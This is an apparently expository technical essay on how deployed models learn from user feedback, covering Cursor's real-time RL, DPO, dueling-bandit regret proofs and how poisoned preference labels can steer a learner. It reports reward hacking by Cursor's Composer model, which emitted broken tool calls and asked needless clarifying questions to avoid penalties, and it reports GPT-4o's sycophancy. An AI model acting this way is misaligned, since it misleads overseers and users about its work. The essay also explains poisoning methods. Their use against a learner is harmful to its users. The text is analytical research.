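# Adversarial manipulation of online preference learning and the limits of regret guarantees

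## How a deployed model learns from comparisons, and what regret measures

Online preference learning trains a model after its release, using people's judgments of its outputs as they use it. Theorists study it through regret bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a learner does than if it had always given the best available answer. Adversarial manipulation occurs when some of the people judging the outputs try to push the model in a direction its other users would not choose. Most published bounds assume that nobody does this.

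The coding editor Cursor uses such a loop. (SpaceX closed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in the week of 3 December, but the engineers' accounts use the old name; see Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model's outputs earn numerical rewards, and training makes outputs that earn higher rewards more likely.

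A cycle starts when software in the editor records what users do with the model's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and calculates an adjustment to all of the model's weights. Engineers then run the new version through a set of tests, including an in-house benchmark called CursorBench. If they see no significant regression, they release it, and the next cycle uses reactions to that version. The whole process takes about five hours. A short cycle helps the training because feedback on an old version is a poor guide to correcting the current one, and training on it raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a test that gave some users the retrained Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These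 gains are small, but the cycle can run several times a day, so there are many chances to add to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning in deployed systems, argues that a developer who ignores the reward signal arriving after release leaves "performance on the table indefinitely".

The Composer post gives no formula for turning a user's reaction into a reward, but an earlier post does. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion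 when users would accept it at least a quarter of the time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By the same arithmetic, feedback from a few accounts could tip a close decision. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.05, so training suppresses it. If a tenth of the feedback on these suggestions instead comes from accounts that always accept them, acceptance rises to 28% and the average reward to +0.03. Training then promotes suggestions that most users don't want, even though the algorithm is working as designed.

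Even without an attacker, a model trained this way can learn to raise its reward in ways nobody intended, which engineers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases. Composer often has to call a tool, such as to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Because a failed task brought a negative reward and a broken call brought none, the model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward function reversed this incentive, and the editing rate would have collapsed if the engineers had not noticed the trend through monitoring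 and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks like these are harder to get away with in production than in simulation, because people trying to get work done are less likely to accept them than a benchmark is. That seems right for ordinary users. But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want and that users want working code. A user trying to make the model worse will approve of the hack.

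### From reactions to preference pairs

Cursor's signals are implicit. A programmer keeps an edit, deletes it or types an irritated reply, but doesn't compare two answers and mark the better one. Conversation logs are generally similar. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that a follow-up message may reveal that a response was wrong or ignored an instruction, but that the logs contain no explicit labels or comparisons. The paper's method instead compares the model's original behaviour with what the model would have done had it already seen the user's next message. Cursor also collects explicit judgments, which Robinson (2026) describes in *Recursive Model Improvement*. They include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments, and tests of which of two model versions users prefer, but Robinson reports that they mainly help the engineers design evaluations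 and harder training tasks.

Most of the theory concerns labelled pairs, so its results describe a loop like Cursor's only by analogy. In this theory, a user gives the model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. The policy, π, is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each response for each prompt. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which one a person preferred. A preference stream is the sequence of such pairs (or of ratings) that a developer uses to update the model over time.

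To learn anything general from pairs, a theorist needs an assumption about where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It posits an unknown score for every response, the true reward $r^*(x, y)$, and says that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

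The sigmoid function σ maps any difference in reward to a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Honest people therefore sometimes prefer the worse response, so a single surprising label is not evidence of manipulation. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. A comparison between two terrible responses therefore looks the same in the data as one between two excellent responses with the same gap.

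The older way to train on such pairs has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it without drifting too far from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do both at once. They started from the fact that the best policy for a given reward r has a known form:

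$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here β sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy itself. Let s stand for the part of the reward that survives, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and write $s_w$ for its value on the response the label favours and $s_l$ for its value on the other. The loss is

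$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big],$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the model's weights to make this loss small.

Each update raises the probability of the favoured response and lowers that of the other. The quantity s acts as the model's implicit reward, and the update is larger the more the implicit rewards disagree with the label. The weight on a pair is 0.12 if the model already ranks the favoured response 2 units ahead, and 0.88 if it ranks it 2 units behind. This is sensible when the labels are honest, since the largest corrections go where the model is most mistaken. But the formula does not account for whether a label is reliable, so when the model has a pair in the right order by 2 units, a false label moves it about seven times as much as a true one.

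Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO for a fixed dataset, collected once before training. In an online version, the current policy generates the pairs of responses to be compared. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) study this arrangement in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, using a trained preference model in place of human judges. They point out that fresh data helps because a policy trained on a fixed dataset can come to favour responses the dataset never covered, where no label would reveal the mistake. The drawback for security is that each label now changes the policy and, through it, the responses people will judge next.

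### The dueling bandit

Theorists simplify this loop to a problem called the dueling bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and discovers their payoffs only by trying them. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the dueling version, in which the learner gets preferences instead of numerical payoffs. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) uses a form close to the language-model case. In round $t$, the learner sees a context $x_t$, picks two actions $a_t$ and $b_t$, and receives a single bit indicating which one won. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the actions are responses, so each round produces one preference pair. A link function converts the gap between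 the two actions' true rewards into the probability that one beats the other. When the link function is the sigmoid, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The bandit model leaves out quite a lot about how deployed systems learn. A bandit algorithm typically uses each label as it arrives and picks both responses partly for how informative the comparison will be. Cursor works in enormous batches, and a coding tool usually shows one response and waits for the user to react. The model's single true reward also implies that every prompt has a best response, but real preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To allow for cycles, theorists replace the best response with something like the von Neumann winner, which, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. The simplification is still worth making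 because it allows a precise definition of learning well.

### True regret and observed regret

The measure that Di and colleagues use is the total reward lost, over T rounds, by showing anything other than the best response. Let $g_t(y)$ be the gap between the highest true reward available for the prompt in round t and the true reward of response y. Then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,g_t(a_t) + g_t(b_t)\,\big].$$

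Each round's true regret is therefore twice the best available reward, minus the rewards of the two responses shown. The best reward counts twice because each response is compared with it. The regret is zero only if both responses are as good as the best available. Nobody running a real system can compute the true regret, because nobody can observe $r^*$.

Another line of work drops the assumption of a stable truth behind the labels. In its most general setting, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) allows an adversary to choose a new table of preference probabilities in every round, so there may be no fixed reward to measure against. The learner's performance can still be measured by its observed regret, which is its loss minus the loss that the best single choice in hindsight would have had on the same feedback.

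The two measures tend to move together when feedback is honest, but they can diverge within three rounds when it is not. Suppose the same prompt keeps recurring and has two possible responses: A, with a true reward of 1, and B, with a true reward of 0. An attacker controls the labels and always reports that B won. The learner compares A with B twice, concludes that B is better, and from then on shows B in both positions. It incurs one unit of observed loss each time it shows the response that was labeled worse.

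| Round | Responses shown | Label | Observed loss | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B preferred | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A and B | B preferred | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B and B | tie | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | | 2 | 4 |

According to these labels, the best fixed choice in hindsight was B in both places, with a loss of 0. The observed regret is therefore 2, and it stops growing in round 3, when the true regret per round doubles. After 1,000 rounds, the observed regret is still 2, while the true regret has reached 1,998. The two false labels could not have been identified from the labels alone, because under the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1, two honest judges in a row would both pick B about 7% of the time.

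Researchers call a regret bound sublinear when the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is what people mean when they say that an algorithm provably learns. Many bounds grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the total is then 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round, and 10,000 over 100 million rounds, or 0.0001 a round. In the three-round example, the observed regret is sublinear because it stops growing altogether, but the true regret is linear because it keeps growing by 2 units a round. A claim of sublinear regret therefore means very little until one knows which regret it refers to and what its proof assumes about the labels. An average also doesn't show when the losses occur. A total of 1,000 over a million rounds could come entirely from 500 rounds in which both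 responses were as bad as they could be in this example.

### What an attacker can control

Published attacks and defences differ a great deal in what they let the attacker touch, and it helps to separate four levels of access.

The narrowest form of manipulation is flipping labels. In the model that Di and colleagues study, the attacker sees the two responses the learner chose and the honest label for which is better, and decides only whether to reverse that label. The corruption budget, C, caps the number of reversals over the whole run. Di and colleagues contrast this attacker with the one in earlier work by Agarwal and others, who had to decide which comparisons to corrupt before the learner picked a pair, and so might waste effort on comparisons that never took place.

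An attacker who chooses the prompts can also choose which topics the false feedback covers. A thousand false labels spread across everything people ask a coding assistant may have little effect among the honest ones, but the same thousand about one obscure library could be most of the feedback the developer ever gets about it. Any user of a public product has this control, because users write their own prompts.

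An attacker who supplies whole pairs writes the prompt, both responses and the label. Someone contributing to a shared preference dataset could do this. Such an attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the target behaviour by chance before approving it. That wait is the main obstacle for a user who can only react to the model's responses, though poisoning through user ratings can partly get around it.

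At the last level, the attacker watches each update, querying the new version of the model to see what the previous feedback achieved and adjusting the next batch. This can be combined with any of the other levels, and it depends heavily on how often the developer updates the model. Someone probing a model on Cursor's schedule could see the effect of their feedback four or five times a day. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year in ChatGPT.

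An ordinary Cursor user chooses prompts, can react dishonestly to the responses, and can try out each new version. In some respects, this user can do much more than the label-flipping attacker in the theory, but in others they can do less, because they cannot reverse anyone else's verdict.

### When honest feedback steers a model wrong

One of those GPT-4o updates went so badly that, from outside, it looked like an attack. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,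 OpenAI's first account of the episode.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces part of the cause to user feedback. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when assessed separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that isolates the ratings from the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

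The tests before release did not stop it. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. The user trial was a weak check because it collected the same kind of feedback, from the same kind of people, that had helped train the model. Benchmarks that do not depend on users' approval, such as CursorBench, at least fail in different ways.

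OpenAI's accounts describe no attacker. As far as anyone knows, people who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer were truthfully reporting that they liked it. In the theory's terms, the corruption budget was zero, and a learner could have had low true regret if the true reward is defined as whatever those clicks reflected. But momentary approval is a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted from the model and of what was good for its users. In an attack, the reward that honest users' labels reflect may be sound, and the attacker misreports it. The two failures can look identical in a finished model, but they need different repairs. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and test future launches for sycophancy. Those changes suit a signal that measured the wrong thing, but they would do little about users who lie in their ratings, unless the lies happened to make the model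 flatter people.

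## How a regret bound is proved when feedback is honest

When every label honestly reflects the true reward, true regret provably grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof is easiest to follow for a linear contextual dueling bandit, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Di and colleagues designed their algorithm for false labels, but setting the corruption budget C to zero in their analysis gives a standard bound for honest feedback. The learner estimates the reward, works out how wrong the estimate could be, and shows pairs that are either good or informative. A counting argument then limits how much the learner has left to learn.

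### Step 1: estimate the reward

The learner computes a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), for each pair of prompt x and response y. For a language model, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the last hidden state, the internal vector from which the model predicts its next token. The proof assumes that the true reward is $r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \varphi(x,y)$ for some unknown list of weights θ*. If the reward depends on something the features leave out, more data will not fix the resulting error.

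Write $z_t = \varphi(x_t, a_t) - \varphi(x_t, b_t)$ for the difference in features between the two responses in round t, and let the label $o_t$ be 1 if $a_t$ won and 0 if it lost. An honest label is 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta^* \cdot z_t)$. The learner picks the weights $\theta_t$ that make the past labels most probable, with a small penalty λ on large weights. These weights satisfy

$$\lambda\,\theta_t = \sum_{i<t} \big(o_i - \sigma(\theta_t \cdot z_i)\big)\, z_i .$$

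Each bracket is the gap between a label and the probability the estimate gave it. The sum gives a label from the first round the same weight as one from the latest round, which makes sense only if the same θ* produced both, so the proof also assumes that the reward stays fixed.

### Step 2: bound the error

The noise in a label is $\varepsilon_i = o_i - \sigma(\theta^* \cdot z_i)$. If the better response has a reward higher by 1, the noise is +0.27 with probability 0.73 and −0.73 with probability 0.27, so it averages zero. The proof requires the noise to average zero given everything that happened before the label arrived, including the choice of pair. It does not require the labels to be independent, which matters online because earlier labels influence which responses people see next.

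Noise of this kind largely cancels. Over n comparisons, its sum grows roughly as √n while the information in the labels grows as n, so the error in the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If the true gap between two responses is 1, an estimate from 100 comparisons will usually fall within about 0.44 of it, and an estimate from 10,000 within about 0.044. But if the labels are biased even slightly in one direction, the sum of the errors also grows as n, and collecting more comparisons does not remove the bias from the estimate.

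With many features, some directions are better known than others. The matrix

$$V_t = \lambda I + \kappa \sum_{i<t} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

keeps track of this. It is large in directions that past comparisons have tested often. Substituting the noise into the equation from step 1 gives

$$\lambda(\theta_t - \theta^*) + \sum_{i<t}\big[\sigma(\theta_t \cdot z_i) - \sigma(\theta^* \cdot z_i)\big] z_i = \sum_{i<t} \varepsilon_i z_i - \lambda\theta^* .$$

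The left side contains errors in predicted probabilities, but the learner needs to know its errors in rewards. If the link function has a slope of at least κ everywhere, an error in reward produces a probability error at least κ times as large, so small probability errors imply small reward errors. Combining this with a limit on how far the noise can add up, Di and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

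$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \rho, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\lambda}\,B + \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{\kappa}\log\tfrac{1 + 2T/\lambda}{\delta}} .$$

Here B is the largest allowed length of θ*, and $\|v\|_{V} = \sqrt{v^{\top} V v}$ is a length that counts errors in well-tested directions more heavily. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid contains the true weights, and it is narrow in well-tested directions and wide in the others.

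### Step 3: choose optimistic pairs

For any two responses a and b, let $u(a,b) = \|\varphi(x,a) - \varphi(x,b)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. The estimated difference in their rewards can be wrong by at most ρu(a, b). The learner shows the pair with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) + \hat r(b) + \rho\, u(a,b),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward. The last term is a bonus for uncertainty, and theorists call the rule optimistic because it favours pairs about which the learner still has a lot to find out.

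Let y* be the best response to the prompt. The learner could have shown y* with $a_t$, or y* with $b_t$, and the pair it did show scored at least as high as either. Adding those two inequalities gives

$$\big[\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(a_t) + \rho\,u(y^*,a_t)\big] + \big[\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(b_t) + \rho\,u(y^*,b_t)\big] \le 2\rho\, u(a_t,b_t).$$

By step 2, the first bracket is at least the true reward lost by showing $a_t$, and the second is at least the reward lost by showing $b_t$. The true regret of the round is therefore at most $2\rho\,u(a_t,b_t)$, so it can be large only when the learner will gain a lot of information from comparing the pair.

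If both positions hold the same response, the uncertainty is zero, so the regret must be zero. The learner in the earlier three-round example showed the worse response in both positions and lost 2 units a round. With honest labels, this learner would almost never do that, but the guarantee fails once false labels leave θ* outside the ellipsoid.

This step works only if the learner can choose both responses. If someone else supplies the pair, we can't infer anything from the pairs the learner could have shown instead. Di and colleagues also assume that the learner can find the highest-scoring pair, which is easy with ten candidates but infeasible when the candidates are all possible paragraphs of text.

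### Step 4: add up the uncertainty

It remains to show that the uncertainties $u_t = u(a_t,b_t)$ cannot stay large for long. Each comparison adds to V, and the determinant of the matrix grows by a known factor:

$$\det V_{t+1} = \det V_t \,\big(1 + \kappa u_t^2\big).$$

Because each feature vector has length at most 1, no difference $z_t$ is longer than 2, which limits how large the determinant can get. Taking logarithms and adding over all rounds gives

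$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\big(1 + \kappa u_t^2\big) \le d \log\Big(1 + \frac{4\kappa T}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

Researchers call this the elliptical potential argument. The total on the left grows only logarithmically with T, so most rounds must have little uncertainty.

A one-dimensional case shows the effect. If every comparison has a feature difference of 1 and κ = λ = 1, the uncertainties are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. Over 1,000 rounds their squares add up to only about 7.5, and the uncertainties themselves to about 62. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns a logarithmic limit on the squares into a limit of order √T on the sum. Multiplying by the radius ρ gives the final bound, where the tilde hides logarithms:

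$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\big(d\sqrt{T}/\kappa\big).$$

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every link function with minimum slope κ. The regret bound holds for any sequence of prompts, even one chosen by a hostile user, as long as the labels are honest.

### What a flat link function costs

The factor 1/κ can be very large. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope at a reward gap of z is $1/(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z})$.

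| Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Slope κ | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Large gaps are hard to measure because the better response nearly always wins. At a gap of 10, honest judges prefer the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 12 about once in 163,000. A learner would need tens of thousands of labels to tell these two gaps apart. κ is the smallest slope over all possible comparisons, so one very bad response is enough to determine the value used throughout the proof.

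Raising the largest gap from 4 to 10 makes the bound about 390 times larger. The guaranteed average regret falls as 1/√T, so reaching the same average takes about 150,000 times as many rounds. The bound also depends on the number of features. Bai and colleagues' experiments use a last hidden state of 4,096 numbers. With that many features and a largest gap of 4, the bound drops below the worst possible regret only after about 840 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cursor's autocomplete model receives about that many requests in two days, although they yield acceptances and rejections rather than comparisons. With a gap of 10, the figure is about 20 trillion. Learners usually do much better than their worst-case bounds, but at this scale the theorem alone guarantees very little about a deployed model.

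Some of this cost comes from the method of proof. Once the learner mostly compares good responses with each other, the gaps are small and the slope is close to 0.25. Di and colleagues exploit this with a second algorithm for the sigmoid, which uses an estimate of the slope at each comparison in place of the worst case. Without false labels, its bound is

$$\tilde O\big(dB^{1.5}\sqrt{T} + d^2B^2(1/\kappa^2 + B/\kappa)\big).$$

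The term that grows with T no longer contains κ. For a largest gap of 10 (B = 5), the factor on √T falls from 22,000 to 11. But the other term, which covers the early rounds when the learner still shows bad responses, is about 12 billion even with a single feature. Ignoring constants again, the new bound is smaller than the old one only after about 300 billion rounds, or about 61,000 rounds with a gap of 4. A model that starts out showing very bad responses may therefore never run long enough for the new bound to improve on the old one.

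### Versions for language models

Bai and colleagues' Theorem 3 is the closest counterpart for language models. In each round, the learner samples one preference pair from its latest policy and refits the reward. It then finds the policy that maximises estimated reward plus an uncertainty bonus, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The regret is again of order d√T divided by a minimum slope. Each policy's regret is measured against the best policy under the same penalty, averaged over prompts from a fixed distribution. The theorem also assumes a linear reward, honest Bradley-Terry labels and exact optimisation in every round.

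The published proof has a gap in its version of step 4. The potential argument works when the summed uncertainties belong to the same vectors that enlarge the matrix. Bai and colleagues sum the uncertainty of the policy's average features, but build the matrix from differences between the two responses in each pair. If the two responses were always identical, the matrix would never grow and the uncertainty would never fall. The theorem may be repairable, since Di and colleagues avoid the problem by using the difference for both the sum and the matrix.

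The algorithm Bai and colleagues ran also differs from the one they analysed. The version they ran combines the DPO loss with a bonus for responses that resemble few earlier ones, and a small neural network estimates the number of similar earlier responses. This bonus matches the one in the analysis only when every prompt-response pair has its own feature.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, drop the linear reward. They assume instead that the optimal policy belongs to a known class, and that no policy in the class changes the log-probability of any response by more than $R_{\max}$ from its reference value. Their bound is of order

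$$\sqrt{D\, e^{2R_{\max}}\, T \log(|\Pi|/\delta)},$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and D measures how hard the class is to learn. The exponential again makes the guarantee weak. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so an average change of 0.02 per token over 500 tokens already requires $R_{\max}$ to be 10, which multiplies the bound by about 22,000.

Zhang and colleagues credit the proof technique to earlier work by Xie and others, and note that the algorithm they analysed differs somewhat from the one they tested. They ran the tests for three iterations, using a small reward model to supply the labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses, a model trained this way from Zephyr-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3%, against 22.2% for ordinary iterative DPO. This suggests that exploration helps a little, but the rate at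 which regret grows with T has hardly any bearing on a run where T is 3.

Other researchers have tried to remove the exponential factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a bound that is polynomial in the other parameters, but it grows with T as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. With the penalty strength β at 1, regret over a million rounds would scale as 10,000 instead of 1,000. The paper conjectures that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another approach, measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards. A response that trails by 12 in reward then adds hardly more regret than one that trails by 10, because both lose almost every comparison. The bounds improve partly because this measure is less sensitive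 to how bad a poor response is.

The learner does not need the uncertainty bonus when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strong enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that regret grows only logarithmically when the learner samples from the best policy under its current estimate. The penalty keeps that policy random, so the learner still tries responses that look mediocre. The bound includes a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where η is the inverse of the penalty strength. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the dependence on the eluder dimension, a measure of the reward class's complexity, but keeps a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, which is about 485 million at a penalty strength of 0.1. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which total regret stays bounded however long the learner runs.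 All three results require honest labels.

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound for personalised online DPO that grows only as log²T. An automated evaluator scores responses on qualities such as correctness and clarity, and the learner uses the user's past choices to infer which trade-offs between these qualities the user accepts. It summarises the trade-offs in a geometric object called a preference cone. A response is dominated if a rival is better according to every rule in the cone. The regret is the number of rounds in which the learner shows a dominated response, rather than the amount of reward lost.

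The theorem assumes prompts from a fixed distribution, a fixed relation between features and scores, and score errors that average zero. It also requires every dominated response to trail some rival by a minimum margin, and the pairs shown to the user must be informative enough about such rivals. It does not assume that the user's labels are honest. The cone used to select responses is also used to measure their regret, so false labels could reshape the cone and leave the regret bound intact. The bound is useful for its intended purpose of sparing users comparisons whose outcome is already clear, but it does not limit true regret.

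Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, do without a reward altogether. They allow cyclic preferences and look for the von Neumann winner. They prove that the duality gap, which measures how far a policy falls short of that winner, shrinks as 1/T for the average of the policies produced during training. The proof does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it uses exact win rates for every response, so it depends on honest judgments at least as heavily as proofs that assume a reward.

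### When regret is only a training loss

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, use the word "regret" for yet another quantity. Their method trains two add-on modules at different speeds and swaps their roles when the slower one does better. Its regret is

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\ell(\theta_T, x_i) - \ell(\theta_{\text{best}}, x_i)\big],$$

where ℓ is the DPO loss, the $x_i$ are labelled preference pairs from one distribution, $\theta_T$ is the final model and $\theta_{\text{best}}$ is the model with the lowest average loss on those pairs. This is a form of observed regret, so a model that perfectly fitted an attacker's labels would score zero.

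Another problem is that the main theorem gives only a lower bound on R(T). Qi and colleagues treat the fact that this bound is smaller when training uses both modules as evidence of lower regret. But a smaller lower bound allows regret to be lower without showing that it is. Their experiments may still support the method, although the theorem gives no upper bound on even the training loss.

### Preferences that drift

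A fixed reward is perhaps the proof's least realistic assumption over a long deployment, because people's tastes change and so does the group of people using a product. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed weights θ* with weights $\theta^*_t$ that can change at every time step. They assume a known limit $B_T$ on the total change, and they multiply a pair's weight by γ, a number slightly below 1, for each step of age so that older labels count for less.

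The analysis uses a fixed dataset of n pairs and bounds how much reward the trained policy loses, as measured by the reward function at the final time step. The bound is of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$, whereas comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. The theorem also requires data from every time step and a reference policy that covers the space of responses.

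In one experiment, Son and colleagues labelled the early part of a dataset with one reward model and the later part with another, then trained Llama 2 on the combined data. When most labels changed and the switch came late, ordinary DPO mainly learned the outdated preferences, and discounting older data improved accuracy by as much as 20%. They also simulated slow change by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting gave accuracies above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time.

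Drift differs from an attack because each label is still honest when a person gives it. The true reward changes, the labels change with it, and a good learner should follow. In an attack, the labels change even though the reward behind honest users' labels stays the same. Speed doesn't distinguish the two, since Son and colleagues' limit on total change allows sudden jumps as well as slow trends, and an attacker could shift labels gradually to resemble a trend. A campaign of false labels could be modeled as a change in $\theta^*_t$, but the learner's "true" target would then be whatever the attacker wanted.

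Discounting can make an attack easier. With γ = 0.95 over 100 equally sized time steps, the latest 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, compared with 20% if every label counts equally. A developer who expects honest preferences to drift has good reason to favor recent labels, but this also gives someone who starts lying today more influence than they would have if the learner discounted old labels less.

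The table lists the assumptions behind the honest-feedback bound, with two additions from the language-model versions.

| Assumption | Step it supports | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward is a weighted sum of known features | 1: estimation | Ensures that some choice of weights is correct |
| The reward stays fixed | 1 and 2: estimation and error bound | Lets the learner pool old and new labels |
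| Labels are unbiased given the past | 2: error bound | Makes the noise cancel, so that the ellipsoid contains the true weights |
| The link slope is at least κ | 2 and 4: error bound and summed uncertainty | Turns errors in probability into errors in reward, at a total cost of 1/κ |
| Features and weights have limited length | 2 and 4: error bound and summed uncertainty | Limits the initial error and the growth of the matrix |
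| The learner chooses both responses | 3: optimistic choice | Keeps each round's regret below twice the radius ρ times the pair's uncertainty |
| The learner can find the best-scoring pair or policy | 3: optimistic choice | Makes the chosen option score at least as high as the alternatives in the proof |
| The label concerns the pair whose uncertainty the proof counts | 4: summed uncertainty | Makes uncertainty fall as comparisons accumulate |
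| Prompts come from a fixed distribution (language-model versions) | The definition of regret | Allows one average to describe performance across prompts |
| The optimal policy is in the known class (*Self-Exploring Language Models*) | Replaces the linear reward in step 1 | Ensures that the learner can represent the policy it is looking for |

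## How an attacker steers a learner that has low regret

The proof for honest feedback shows that a learner finds the best response according to whatever reward produced the labels. If an attacker replaces each label with one drawn from a different reward, the same proof applies to that reward, so the learner finds the response that scores highest under it.

An attacker picks a target behaviour and alters the feedback so that every alternative looks worse than the target by at least some margin ρ. Each time the learner picks an alternative, its observed regret grows by at least ρ, so a learner whose observed regret never exceeds R can pick alternatives at most R/ρ times. The attacker alters feedback only in those rounds, because it leaves feedback on the target unchanged. If R is sublinear, those rounds are a vanishing share of the total. The learner picks the target in all the other rounds,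 so if the target is actually worse than the best response by a fixed amount, true regret grows linearly. This doesn't contradict the learner's regret guarantees, because the bound on true regret assumes honest feedback and the bound on observed regret still holds.

In the earlier three-round example, the attacker falsified two labels and did not need to falsify any more, because the learner had stopped comparing A with B.

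### From two algorithms to every low-regret learner

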